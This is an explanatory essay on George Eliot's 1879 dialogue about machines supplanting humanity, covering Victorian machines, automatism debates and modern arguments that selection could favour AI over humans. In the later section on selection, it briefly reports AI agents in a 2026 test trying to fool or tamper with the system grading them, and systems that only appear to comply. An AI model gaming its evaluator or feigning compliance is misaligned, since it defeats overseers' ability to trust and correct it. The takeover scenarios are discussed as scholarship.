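# George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879): an essay on machines replacing humanity

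## What is the essay, and which machines of the 1870s prompted it?

"Shadows of the Coming Race" is a short comic dialogue in which two friends argue over whether machines will one day replace humanity. The English novelist George Eliot wrote it for *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), her last book. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans (1819–1880), whose novels include *Middlemarch* and *Daniel Deronda*. Her partner, George Henry Lewes, was a critic and philosopher who had taken up physiology and written on whether animals are automata. The essay's title comes from Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) had already described machines that evolve and threaten their makers.

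### The book and its two speakers

The book consists of eighteen essays, which Eliot attributes to an invented minor scholar called Theophrastus Such. He is named after her model, Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle who wrote brief sketches of human types. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Helen Small (2020) describes Eliot as returning to that cruder form after the subtleties of the realist novel. Many of the essays mock a type, such as the man who defers too much or the author who writes too readily. "Shadows", the seventeenth, turns from the present to the future.

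Eliot's narrator in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* is a bachelor with awkward feet, a long upper lip and indistinct speech. His one publication failed, so people introduce him as "the author of a book you have probably not seen." He laughs at other people's delusions and admits that he must share them. He also distrusts any opinion that comforts wounded vanity, so the name of his friend Trost, German for "consolation", is a minor joke. Trost expects this to become the best of all possible worlds before the solar system ends, a hope that Small connects with the philosopher Leibniz.

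Lewes, who acted as Eliot's literary agent, was in the last stages of enteritis when he sent the text of the book to the publisher Blackwood on 21 November 1878, and he died nine days later. Small also reports that Nancy Henry, a modern editor of the book, found that the last two essays originally stood in the reverse order, so "Shadows" would have closed the volume. The published book ends instead with "The Modern Hep! Hep! Hep!", an essay on national feeling and the treatment of the Jews.

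The dialogue begins with Trost's habitual reassurance that machinery will soon do all the ugly work by which people earn their bread. The narrator finds this less cheering than Trost intends, because some people may be unfit for anything higher. He thinks of the delicate instruments he has lately seen or heard about, and wonders whether "steely organisms" will supersede the human race. Trost answers that machines are our slaves and stop when we stop. The narrator replies that they might come to feed, repair and reproduce themselves, and might work better for having no consciousness. Trost, now angry, says that people will always direct the machines and will spend their freed time on higher thought. The narrator then describes how humanity would dwindle and disappear, leaving a planet of busy machines that cannot see, hear or feel. Trost calls this absurd. When the narrator says it is well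 argued from the premises, Trost demands to know whose premises they are. The narrator admits that they are floating about in the air like germs and that "Nobody really holds them."

### The coin balance at the Bank of England

The narrator claims to have seen only one of the machines he describes, a device at the Bank of England that tests sovereigns (gold coins worth one pound). He calls it a "little steel Rhadamanthus," after a judge of the dead in Greek myth. He has been "told of" the others.

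The Bank needed such a machine because gold coins lose weight as they wear. George Ansell, in *The Royal Mint* (1871), gives the legal limits: a new sovereign weighed 123.274 grains, and below 122.5 it was no longer legal tender. The permitted loss was about three quarters of a grain, or a twentieth of a gram. Ansell reprints a Bank table showing average wear of roughly 4.3 grains a century, so an ordinary sovereign became too light after some eighteen years. No cashier could see the difference. Scales could detect it, but according to the Science Museum Group's note on its *Model of the balance used for weighing and sorting coins*, different balances gave different results, which caused confusion in 1842 when an announcement revealed how much of the coinage had worn below standard.

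William Cotton, the Bank's Governor, invented a machine to settle the matter. A steam engine drove it, and its case was a brass box about the size of a table clock. The journalist W. H. Wills watched it at work, and British History Online's *The Bank of England* reproduces his description, from which the sequence is clear:

1. A clerk fills a sloping trough with up to two hundred sovereigns, standing on edge one against another.
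2. The weight of the coins behind pushes the front coin onto a tiny table, no bigger than the pan of a coin scale.
3. The table sinks under the coin. A coin of full weight presses it further down than a light one.
4. Two small hammers move back and forth beside the table at different heights, and the higher one always strikes first.
5. If the coin is light, it is still high enough for the upper hammer to hit, and the blow knocks it into a receiver on the right. The lower hammer then comes forward and meets nothing.
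6. If the coin has its full weight, the upper hammer passes over it. The lower hammer strikes its edge and sends it to the left.
7. The table rises again for the next coin.

The machine weighed thirty-three sovereigns a minute. Clerks put the good ones back into circulation. A second machine slit the light ones, and the Bank then weighed them together, charged the shortfall to the banker who had paid them in, and sent the metal to the Mint for recoining.

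Small says the Bank introduced these machines in 1851 and credits John Herschel, then Master of the Mint, but this appears to confuse the Bank with the Mint. According to an engineer's 1895 obituary, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *James Murdoch Napier*, the Bank had used Cotton's machine, built by David Napier, since 1841. In 1851 Herschel ordered five machines for the Royal Mint from Napier's firm, and the Mint's needs required "a complete change in the mechanical arrangement". The Science Museum Group dates Cotton's patent to 1842, a year after the obituary has the machine in use, but it also dates the Mint's improved version to 1851. Oldham explained Cotton's invention to civil engineers in 1843, in *Description of the Automaton Balance for Weighing Coins*. The early 1840s are therefore the right date for the Bank.

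Eliot's wording also fits the Bank's design. Her narrator sees each coin found "wanting or sufficient" and sent to right or left, a two-way sort. The Royal Mint Museum's *Automatic balance* explains that the Mint's balance had three outlets because the Mint had to catch new coins that were too heavy as well as those that were too light.

It is harder to tell which model Eliot had in mind. The Science Museum Group's *Gold coin testing and sorting machine* is a Napier device of brass, steel and mahogany from the Bank's bullion department. The Science Museum Group's *Sovereign weighing machine by L. Oertling* also came from the Bank, and Oertling made it sometime between 1869 and 1888. Either way, the idea was almost forty years old when it alarmed Eliot's narrator.

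### Instruments for heat, sound and quickness

Other items on the list were much newer. The narrator groups three of them as instruments that deal with "the invisible, the impalpable, and the unimaginable":

- A **micrometer** measures very small distances, usually by the turns of a fine screw. Astronomers fitted one to the eyepiece of a telescope to measure the tiny gaps between stars.
- A **thermopile** is a stack of joints between two different metals. When one face is warmer than the other, a weak electric current flows, and a needle shows its strength. Physicists used it to detect radiant heat too faint for a thermometer.
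- The **tasimeter** was Thomas Edison's attempt to do better. Heat made a rod of hard rubber swell and press on a button of carbon. The pressure lowered the carbon's electrical resistance, and a needle moved. Edison took it to Wyoming in July 1878 to look for heat from the sun's outer atmosphere during an eclipse.

The microphone on the list also dates from 1878, when David Hughes, an inventor working in London, showed that a loose contact between pieces of carbon could turn slight vibrations into changes in an electric current, which a telephone earpiece made audible. The standard demonstration was to let people hear a fly's footsteps, and the narrator mentions the fly. Lewes posted the manuscript that November, so Eliot was writing about inventions only months old.

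The "cunning wires and wheels and pointing needles" that register "your and my quickness" are harder to identify, because Eliot does not name the apparatus. A likely candidate is the chronoscope, an electrically controlled clock with which physiologists timed, to about a thousandth of a second, how fast a person responded to a signal. Such work began when astronomers noticed that two observers timing the same star disagreed by a steady amount, which they called the personal equation. The narrator knows the term, and in the first essay he wishes for a similar correction to moral judgment that would show each man how far his own temper bends his opinions. The needles provide the kind of measurement he wished for, but he does not enjoy it.

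Eliot knew such equipment better than her narrator does. Sally Shuttleworth's *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) examines the machines Eliot saw on visits to laboratories, in what Shuttleworth calls the great age of experimental physiology. Researchers were then building "self-recording" instruments, in which the body produces its own written trace, for instance when a pulse moves a pen. They hoped to measure every part of bodily life, and some believed they would eventually record the flow of thought and emotion too. The narrator exaggerates this hope when he expects the microphone soon to pick up the noise of "our various follies" talking to one another inside the brain.

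### The machine for drawing the right conclusion

Shuttleworth argues that the essay's "machine for drawing the right conclusion" is William Stanley Jevons's "logical piano". The essay doesn't mention Jevons or a piano, but the description closely fits his invention, which he had made public nine years before the book came out.

Jevons was an economist and logician who worked in Manchester. History of Information's *William Stanley Jevons Constructs the First Logic Machine to Solve Complicated Problems* dates his work on the machine to 1866–1870 and its demonstration to the Royal Society to 1870. He had already made at least one version that did not satisfy him. The Computer History Museum's *Logical Piano Lessons* quotes him describing a later version as like "a large accordion or a very small piano", with 21 keys. Sixteen stood for four terms and their negatives, each as both the subject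 and the predicate of a statement. The other five were for "is", an "or" on each side of the statement, the full stop and finishing.

The machine works by elimination, starting with a display of every possible combination of the terms. As the operator enters each premise, rods remove the combinations that contradict it, according to the historian William Aspray, quoted in The Science Bookstore's *Jevons logical machine 1870* (2019). The combinations still in view are the ones the premises allow.

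An example with three terms shows how this works. A means "is a sovereign", B means "is gold" and C means "is metal", and a small letter means that the property is absent. Since each term can be present or absent, there are eight combinations. The operator enters the premises "all A are B" and "all B are C".

| Combination | In words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | sovereign, gold, metal | stays |
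| ABc | sovereign, gold, not metal | removed by "all B are C" |
| AbC | sovereign, not gold, metal | removed by "all A are B" |
| Abc | sovereign, not gold, not metal | removed by "all A are B" |
| aBC | not a sovereign, gold, metal | stays |
| aBc | not a sovereign, gold, not metal | removed by "all B are C" |
| abC | not a sovereign, not gold, metal | stays |
| abc | not a sovereign, not gold, not metal | stays |

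Four combinations remain. Only one contains A, and it also contains C, so all sovereigns are metal. The operator still has to read that conclusion off the display, but the machine has done the reasoning behind it.

Each further term doubles the number of combinations. The piano's four terms gave sixteen, and ten would have given 1,024. Jevons once considered a ten-term machine and found that it would fill a wall of his library. Writing about his invention with Charles Babbage's calculating engines in mind, he held that machines could, "in theory at least", rival the best mathematicians in every branch of their science, a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026). He thought the piano "quite as likely to be laughed at as admired", and the Museum of the History of Science's *Victorian computation* adds that people did laugh, after which he went back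 to economics. His work there included a study of coins, which the narrator's other machine handles. Ansell cites a pamphlet in which Jevons showed that coins wore out faster in the East End of London than in the West End, because East Enders threw them down on rough and sandy benches.

The piano cannot check whether the premises its operator enters are true. Suppose B now means "is silver" and C means "tarnishes". When the operator enters "all sovereigns are silver" and "all silver things tarnish", the piano removes the same four combinations, and the display shows that all sovereigns tarnish. The deduction is valid, but the conclusion is false because a sovereign is gold, and somebody has to look at a coin to find the mistake.

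This is the point of the narrator's joke that the machine will "doubtless by-and-by" become "an automaton for finding true premises". He talks as if that were the next small improvement, but finding true premises is a different kind of task from anything the rods can do. His own prophecy has the same weakness as the tarnished sovereigns. He can defend the steps, but he can't name anyone when Trost asks whose premises they start from.

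## How does the narrator argue that machines will replace people, and how does Trost answer?

The narrator moves from arguing that machines will leave people without work to arguing that people will die out. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because people can stay alive without work. To connect the two, he needs the further claim that idleness makes people feeble and nearly childless.

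### The argument about work

Trost expects machines to free human energy for "loftier purposes". The narrator worries that people who "are not fit for the highest" work will have nothing to do once the humbler kinds have gone, and is tempted to wish for "an occasional famine of invention" to protect them.

The narrator complains of "the perfunctory way" in which educated people carry out some of the most exalted tasks, then describes the coin balance, which weighs every sovereign with the same precision. The book's previous essay, "Moral Swindlers", attacks "lax, make-shift work" in all ranks and describes careful workmanship as a moral duty. The narrator's argument is therefore that machines will do the simple jobs, which are the only jobs some people can do, and that educated people are not safe in difficult jobs because they do them badly enough for a machine to do better.

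The last of these claims is the weakest. People who do a hard job carelessly may be able to do it well, and better training might be all they need. The coin balance also outperformed the Bank's cashiers only at comparing weights, so we can infer little from it about the work of a judge or a minister.

Whether machines reduce the number of jobs depends on the kind of machine. The historian Aaron Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2019), separates technology that makes each worker more productive from automation proper, which abolishes a whole category of job. When technology makes workers more productive, the effect on jobs depends on sales. If a machine doubles what each worker makes and sales triple, the factory needs 50% more workers. If sales rise by only half, it needs 25% fewer. Benanav notes that until the 1960s manufacturing employment grew fastest where technology was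 improving fastest, because prices fell and people bought more. This supports Trost's confidence about work in general, but it does not help the narrator's least able people, who need jobs that they themselves can do.

### The argument about extinction

The narrator spreads his case for extinction over two speeches and does not give the steps in order. Rearranged, they are:

1. Machines need less and less tending as they improve. Trost has said so himself.
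2. Each new structure has effects that its inventor did not foresee. By design or by accident, a machine eventually appears that finds its own material, repairs its own wear and reproduces "by some process of fission or budding".
3. Natural selection then favours these machines over people.
4. Most people have already degenerated, because machines have left them so little to do. They are pale, flabby and weak-minded, and their few children are sickly.
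5. A small class of inventors and calculators has kept its wits, but the effort of following the machines' discoveries wears out their nerves.
6. Humanity vanishes, and the machines carry on without it.

The narrator compares the machines' owners to characters in fables who command demons or djinns and must keep them supplied with work. Walter Scott retold such a legend about the wizard Michael Scot, whose demon dammed a river and split a hill into three before Scot set it to making ropes out of sand. Such demons are dangerous because they obey too quickly. The comparison undermines Trost's description of machines as slaves, since perfect slaves who never attack anyone might still ruin their masters by leaving them nothing to do.

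The comparison also obscures a missing step in the narrator's argument. Scot had to find work for his demon, but a coin balance stands still when it has no coins in it. The narrator therefore needs to explain why people would keep the machines running after they had begun to suffer from it. Competition between manufacturers might be one reason, but he does not mention it.

### Trost's replies

Trost's main reply is that machines depend on people: "When we cease, they cease." This was true of every machine in 1879, since someone had to build it, supply it with material and read its results. A machine that displaced its attendants would soon have stopped.

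The narrator answers with Trost's own statement that machines need less tending as they improve. This is a good debating point, but it doesn't show that machines will ever need no tending. If each improvement halves the daily care that a machine needs, from eight hours to four, then two, then one, it will always need some. Machines would also have to take over the last human jobs, including mining metal and mending one another, and the narrator simply supposes that one day they will. A reader in the LessWrong forum's discussion *Shadows of the Coming Race (1879)* points out that no single machine would have to reproduce by itself, because machines could run the mines and factories that produce other machines. This makes the narrator's supposition easier to accept, and Butler had already suggested something like it in *Erewhon*.

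Trost's reply also has a modern mathematical counterpart. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model a population of people and a population of AI systems. The AI systems fail at random, then recover on their own or because people restore them. Some of their activity helps people and some harms them, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the systems cannot restore themselves, then harming people enough to shrink the human population leaves fewer people to restore them, so further failures reduce their number and the harm eases. Under these assumptions, the human population cannot dwindle to nothing. Trost is therefore right about machines that depend completely on people, though the model does not determine whether the human population recovers, settles or keeps fluctuating.

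Trost adds that machines only bring reports "which we decipher and make use of", which leaves people in charge. The narrator responds by imagining a parliament of machines. One "honourable instrument", descended from the electric battery, discharges a current into another, whose ancestors were cutting tools. The discharge changes the "Estimates" (the government's requests to Parliament for money), which in turn changes the "Funds". The Funds are probably government stock, which people commonly called by that name. Its price moved with political news, which would explain why the narrator says people call the Funds "sensitive". The LessWrong reader instead takes the Funds to be the accounts that hold the money.

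The narrator uses the parliament to argue that public business could go on without minds. A speech changes a budget, which changes a price, so he replaces the speech with a spark. He puns on "motions", which can be proposals in a debate or movements of a machine, and calls them "infallible in logic". But a parliament also has to decide what a country should want, and logic does not settle that, which is again the problem of the true premises.

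Trost also objects that machines are "extensions of the human organism", like stronger limbs and finer fingertips, and so can no more supersede people than a hand can supersede its body. Small compares this view with the work of the German philosopher Ernst Kapp, who in 1877 described tools as projections of human organs, although there is no record that Eliot owned his book. The narrator never answers the objection directly, but he imagines a self-reproducing machine, which undermines the objection because something that fed itself and had offspring would no longer be a limb.

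The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* reports a recent suggestion by the biologists Paul Rainey and Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", much as two microbes once fused to form the complex cell. If people and machines could reproduce only together, neither would gain by displacing the other. The idea is speculative, however, and it treats machines as partners, whereas Trost imagines them as tools.

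Trost also insists that new machines create new work for the mind, because each one takes new skill to build and often sharper faculties to read. He imagines a brass button that does all the scavengers' work in London and frees their brains for "high speculations", including the study of the "spiral vortices" behind epic poems. The principle is sensible even though the example is silly, since the telescope gave astronomers more to explain than they had before.

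The narrator accepts that there would be plenty to study but doubts that many people could study it. Trost has boasted that the work would occupy stronger minds than the narrator's for "many generations, perhaps aeons", but in the narrator's story the sheer quantity of it fatally exhausts the last inventors, who are still able to do it. He could have answered more simply that if machines could draw conclusions and find true premises, they could also interpret their own results, and the new work would not need people at all.

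### The reflective carp

Finally, Trost attacks the narrator's competence, calling him an incurable dilettante in science who has never understood "the action of any delicate machine". Trost has a point, because anyone who knew how the coin balance worked, with its sinking table and two hammers, would know that it was not going to reproduce. One LessWrong reader compares Trost's remark with the modern reply that people who train AI models can see that the risk is imaginary.

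The narrator accepts the insult and tries to use it to his advantage. He says he is closer than Trost to the human average, so he can better imagine what will happen to average people. Fish probably have fewer false expectations of each other than people have of them, he argues, and anglers are always surprised when fish ignore a carefully chosen bait. Trost should therefore think of him as "a sort of reflective and experienced carp". He adds that the more energy a being has, the harder it must be for that being to imagine its own death.

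This explains why Trost might reject the prophecy even if it were true, but it is not evidence that the prophecy is true. Someone may be an authority on people without knowing anything about the machines that might replace them. The narrator's explanation of Trost could also apply to the narrator himself. If energy makes Trost hopeful, disappointment may make the narrator gloomy, and in the first essay he worries that his general view of human life might be "a mere prose lyric expressing my own pain and consequent bad temper".

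### From "could" to "must"

The narrator says that once machines reproduce, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field". Small calls this bad logic, because the narrator moves too quickly from processes that nobody can know about to an emphatic statement of their consequences. The criticism is fair, but the narrator begins the sentence with "This last stage having been reached", so he claims only that people must go if such machines arise. His mistake is to assume that the machines' ability to reproduce would be enough to remove people.

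Natural selection requires three things, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), take from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation**: individuals differ from one another.
- **Differential fitness**: some of them survive and reproduce better than others because of those differences.
- **Heredity**: offspring resemble their parents in the features that matter.

The narrator mentions reproduction but not variation. If his machines made perfect copies of themselves, they would never improve. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, had already included variation in "Ye Machine", a paper he gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. Marshall's machine makes others like itself, which "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances", and those that suit their surroundings find fuel most easily and last longest. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early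 ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes the passage.

Even this explains only why better machines replace worse ones. For machines to replace people, the two must also compete for something both need. Suppose there is one machine for every thousand people, and machines multiply by 2 per cent a year and people by 1 per cent. After about 700 years there are as many machines as people, and after another 700 there are a thousand machines for each person. If each kind has its own supplies, the human population grows throughout. But if both depend equally on one fixed supply, the same difference in growth rates cuts humanity to about a thousandth of its original size. Machines and people might compete for land or coal, but the narrator doesn't specify any such shared need.

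He gives a different reason for his "must": people will "long before" have begun to degenerate. By then idleness has already ruined most people and overwork is destroying the rest, so selection plays little part. The idea was more respectable then than it is now, because many Victorians, including Darwin, believed that children could inherit the effects of their parents' disuse of an organ. Modern biology rejects that kind of inheritance. Weakness can still spread when it no longer kills people or keeps them from having children, but this usually takes many generations and does not by itself lower the birth rate. Birth rates have fallen in country after country, as Boudry and Friederich note, but as part of a change in which far fewer infants die.

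Dan Hendrycks defends a modern version of the argument from selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI. Systems differ, developers adapt new ones from old ones, and those that are cheaper, more accurate or more self-preserving are more likely to replace people and other systems. Hendrycks finds that car designs and legal systems also meet the conditions, so meeting them is not enough to make something a rival of humanity. He thinks AI agents are different because they could reduce humanity's fitness to zero.

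Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters who does the selecting. Farmers decide which cattle breed and can choose the docile ones, so competition among farmers does not produce fierce cattle. They expect customers, engineers and regulators to shape AI in a similar way. But they agree that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision. The narrator's machines reproduce this way, so the comparison with farming supports Trost's answer only while people control how machines reproduce.

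Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments. In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that evolving AI may "replace or at least dominate humans" if people fail to act. Breeders can also make mistakes. Lo and Zhao show that when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly, heavy penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. They cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

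In Lo and Zhao's model, when machines can recover and multiply quickly without people, people survive if a large enough share of AI activity helps them and die out if the share stays too low. The share needed is one half if helpful and harmful activity have equal and opposite effects and AI's influence can grow without limit. When the number of people also affects how well they can restore AI systems, the result can depend on the timing of the random failures. So even after the narrator's "last stage", extinction is possible but not inevitable.

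### Three of the four tenets of "automation discourse"

Small finds the same haste in the narrator's treatment of the machines he already knows. A device that does one narrow job convinces him that later devices will do almost anything. She compares this with what Benanav calls "automation discourse", a recurring theory that technology is about to make most human work unnecessary. Benanav lists four tenets, and Small finds the first three in the essay. The match is looser than the count suggests:

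| Benanav's tenet | In the essay |
|---|---|
| Advanced machines are already displacing workers, and unemployment is rising. | The narrator fears this, but he does not mention anyone who has lost a job. |
| This shows that a largely automated society is close. | Trost says machines will "soon" do the ugly work. The narrator looks ahead "a thousand years or so". |
| Automation should free everyone from toil, but it may be a nightmare because most people must work to live. | Trost describes the freedom and the narrator the nightmare, but the narrator blames incapacity and degeneration rather than lost wages. |
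| Only a universal basic income can prevent disaster. | Neither man suggests paying people who have no work. |

People feared losing work to machines before 1879. Benanav traces predictions of nearly automatic factories to books of the 1830s, including one by Charles Babbage, and finds that such predictions returned in the 1930s, 1950s, 1980s and 2010s. He does not think this repetition refutes them, since the predicted breakthroughs could still come at any time.

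## Why are the successor machines unconscious, and did Eliot mean it?

Eliot's narrator expects the machines that replace humanity to be unconscious. He calls consciousness "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things" that accompanies human actions without producing them, so a machine loses nothing by lacking it. His machines can run a parliament because they have "the suitable molecular adjustments". In the end, nobody is left "even to enjoy the silence" as the machines fill a planet with "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions".

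He presents this view of consciousness as something he has "been given to understand". By 1879 scientists had been arguing about it in public for five years.

### Huxley's steam-whistle

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) as an address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science at Belfast. He began with the French philosopher Descartes's view that animals are unconscious machines, and collected evidence that complicated behaviour can occur without consciousness. For example, a frog that has lost the front part of its brain still swims, jumps clear of a book in its path, and croaks when someone strokes a certain patch of its back.

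Huxley compared the frog with a former French sergeant who had spells in which he noticed little except what he touched. During one of them, the man wrote to his general to ask for a medal. His doctor, Mesnet, kept pulling away the top sheet, and the man carried on writing on the one beneath. The fifth sheet held only his signature, but he went back over the blank space and made corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley conceded that nobody could prove the man was unconscious, but thought the frog's case made it reasonable to assume he was.

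He nevertheless rejected Descartes's view that animals are unconscious. He argued that complex things rarely appear in nature all at once, and that animals have a less developed form of the brain structures on which human consciousness depends, so they probably feel. But he thought changes in the brain produce both the movement and the feeling, and the feeling has no more power over the body than a steam-whistle has over a locomotive. Huxley then extended the argument to people, whom he called "conscious automata". When someone decides to raise an arm, the sense of deciding is only a sign of the brain state that causes the movement. The Victorians called this theory automatism, and philosophers later named its view of consciousness epiphenomenalism.

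The idea quickly spread beyond scientists. On 7 November 1874 The Spectator quoted Huxley's steam-whistle passage and pointed out that he applied the idea to people too.

Unlike Huxley's automata, the narrator's machines do not feel. But Huxley admitted that he would have been glad to find Descartes right that animals feel nothing, because the struggle for existence must involve a "frightful quantity of pain". The narrator imagines a world where this wish has come true and the fittest beings work as "mutely and painlessly" as minerals changing underground.

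### Lewes's reply

Eliot's partner Lewes answered Huxley in the "Animal Automatism" part of *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877). He said he was attacking the plain meaning of Huxley's words and suspected that Huxley would disown some of it.

Lewes thought that a change in the brain and the feeling that accompanies it were one event, known in two ways, so the change did not cause the feeling. We see a tuning fork's vibration as movement and hear it as a note. He argued that the movement does not turn into the note, since both are ways of perceiving the same fork. In the same way, an event that an observer would describe as a change in the nerves is a feeling to the person having it. If the nervous change moves the arm, the feeling moves it too, because they are the same thing.

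He also rejected the comparison with the whistle, because a locomotive's later movements do not depend on whether it has whistled. But when a hand moving over a surface meets a wet or rough patch, he argued, the feeling changes what the hand does next. Huxley could reply that the nervous change redirects the hand and the feeling merely accompanies it. Both men expect the hand to move in the same way, so watching it cannot settle the matter.

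Lewes thought that people feel much more than they notice. He once called "Johnson" and then "Wilson" to a waiter who had fallen asleep in a tavern, and the man snored on. When he called "waiter", the man raised his head and said "yessir". Lewes concluded that all three words had reached the man's senses, though only one meant anything to him. The sergeant might likewise have lacked ordinary awareness without being a machine.

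Lewes was wrong, however, about what machines could do. He wrote that an inventor might build a mechanical dog that barked at a beggar, but never one that barked one day and wagged its tail the next because the beggar had fed it. He also said physiologists knew that a mind was directing Kempelen's chess-player, a famous fake automaton with a man hidden inside, because no machine could respond to an opponent's unforeseen moves. Computers now beat the best human players, and programs change their behaviour through experience. Unless those programs feel, adaptable behaviour is not the proof of feeling that Lewes took it to be.

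### The argument from selection

The narrator combines Huxley's theory with Darwin's. In order, his argument is:

1. Physical changes in the body produce everything people do. Consciousness accompanies some of these changes and causes none.
2. Natural selection favours a feature only if it helps its owners to survive or reproduce.
3. Selection therefore cannot favour a conscious being over an unconscious one that behaves in the same way.
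4. So the fittest beings may have no consciousness at all.

The conclusion follows as long as it keeps the word "may". It also suits the narrator's definition of the fittest as "the most persistent groups of movements" and those best able to absorb new ones, since that definition does not involve experience.

In *Are We Automata?*, the American psychologist William James (1879) reversed the argument. His article appeared in January, two months after Lewes posted Eliot's manuscript to the publisher. James wrote that consciousness seems to have developed gradually through the animal kingdom, as useful organs do. He inferred that it must be useful, and therefore must do something.

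James suggested that consciousness makes a complex brain more reliable. A simple nervous system reacts reliably, but only to a few things. A complex brain can react to almost anything, but its "hair-trigger" organisation makes it as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. James compared it to a player throwing dice, and thought that consciousness loaded the dice by fixing attention on what mattered to the animal. If he was right, a purely physical machine could not be both as versatile and as infallible as the narrator's machines. But James admitted that an unstable brain might behave well enough on average without consciousness.

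His argument from pleasure and pain is harder to answer. Burns and suffocation hurt, while food and rest are pleasant. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would hold its head under water and die within four or five minutes, but only if its enjoyment affected what it did. If feelings have no effects, selection cannot have matched them to what helps or harms the body, and a burn might as easily have felt delightful. A supporter of automatism can say that fixed laws tie each feeling to a particular brain state, but must then explain why those laws happen to join pain to injury.

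The inference that consciousness is useful because it developed gradually is weaker, since evolution also produces by-products. Selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and the red colour of blood came with it. Consciousness might likewise have come with complex brains without doing anything. This gives Huxley a reply to James, but it creates a difficulty for the narrator.

### Would the machines be unconscious?

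If consciousness is a by-product of complex organisation, complex machines may have it too. Huxley's comparison of consciousness to a locomotive's whistle obscures this possibility, because an engineer can build a locomotive without a whistle. Elsewhere in the address, Huxley compared the brain producing sensation to an iron rod giving off heat when hammered, and nobody can hammer the rod without heating it. If consciousness is like that heat, machines that do things as complicated as human language might be as conscious as people are.

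The narrator therefore needs another premise, perhaps that only living tissue can produce consciousness. Instead he points to minerals, which undergo elaborate changes in "the dark laboratory of the earth's crust" and feel nothing. But his machines hold debates, unlike minerals, so the comparison is weak evidence that the machines are unconscious. Automatism also prevents him from finding better evidence, because if feelings never affect behaviour, nothing a machine does could show that it lacks them.

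The minerals connect the essay with John Tyndall, the physicist who presided over the Belfast meeting and tried to explain living and lifeless nature together. Small quotes the critic Ian Duncan, who argues in *Human Forms* (2019) that the narrator draws on an older idea, that life is continuous with the formation of minerals "at a base molecular level". Duncan traces this idea to the German philosopher Herder and says that Tyndall and the anatomist Richard Owen revived it. In Duncan's view, the essay "capsizes" Tyndall's attempt to join the organic and the inorganic. Tyndall's view gave matter more dignity, since the stuff of rocks could become a living, thinking creature. The narrator reverses this progression, moving from thinking creatures to beings as blind and deaf as "the inmost rock".

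According to Gail Marshall's review of *Human Forms*, Duncan also compares the essay with the end of *On the Origin of Species*, where Darwin celebrates the evolution of "endless forms most beautiful". In the narrator's future, evolution continues but nobody is left to find its products beautiful. Continuity does not make this outcome more likely than the one Tyndall preferred. If matter has already organised itself into creatures that feel, it might do so again in machines.

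### Idle or harmful?

The narrator calls consciousness idle, but he also treats it as a nuisance, which it could be only if it had effects. At his most careful he says only that machines do no worse without it: they act "not the less infallibly" and are "none the less tremendously potent". Automatism, the view that consciousness has no effects on the body, supports that much. But he also treats consciousness as a parasite and calls it a "stumbling of our organisms on their way to unconscious perfection", and something with no effects cannot feed on a host or make anybody stumble. He also promises the "immense advantage" of ridding the air of "screaming consciousnesses". If automatism is true, people without consciousness would scream just as loudly, because screams come from lungs and throats.

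He also compares consciousness to a fowl tied upside down to a horseman's saddle, "screeching irrelevantly". The fowl does not steer, but it has effects, since it adds weight and might frighten the horse. Huxley's whistle has a similar flaw, since blowing it uses steam from the boiler. The narrator could say instead that consciousness uses the body's energy, so selection might remove it as waste. But then consciousness would have effects, and if some can be harmful, others may be useful.

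The word "stumbling" has some basis in fact. Lewes noticed that a child learning to read attends to every letter, while a practised reader hardly notices them. James agreed that consciousness fades as actions become habits, and that it is "agonisingly intense" when someone hesitates before a dangerous leap. The narrator concludes that perfect action would need no consciousness, whereas James concluded that consciousness helps when habit is not enough. Both explanations fit the observation, but the narrator's machines keep making new discoveries, which they could not do by habit alone.

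### The value of experience

A planet of unconscious machines seems dreadful because readers think a speech ought to have a listener. The narrator measures fitness by the persistence of groups of movements, and by that measure nothing has gone wrong, since the most persistent groups have survived. His regret about the silence depends on a belief that experience is worth having, which his measure of fitness leaves out.

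He needs some such belief even to praise the machines. He says they will do the world's work "better than we could do it" and calls their condition "perfection". James argued that the words "Use, Advantage, Interest, Good" do not apply where there is no consciousness. He wrote that, in purely physical terms, a festering corpse is as real and as desirable as a live chancellor. Some philosophers disagree and hold that a beautiful world would be good even if nobody ever saw it, but they too judge the world by something other than its ability to last. The narrator's argument could at most predict which beings will survive, and it gives no reason to think that nothing of value would disappear with the others.

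### "Nobody really holds them"

When the narrator disowns his premises, he adds that they have found a "nidus", or nest, among his "melancholy fancies". He says these premises are as far from real belief as walking on one's head for a show is from running away from an explosion. He judges belief by what people do when something is at stake, and by that test he has a point, since people who call pain a mere by-product still hurry to relieve it.

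However, "Nobody really holds them" is false as a report of what people said. Huxley told a large audience that human beings are conscious automata. James complained that the mathematician W. K. Clifford treated the theory as "a dogma essential to salvation", and that D. A. Spalding put it into all his book notices for *Nature*. But Huxley's address doesn't describe machines that breed or claim that consciousness gets in the way, so the narrator is disowning more than Huxley's theory.

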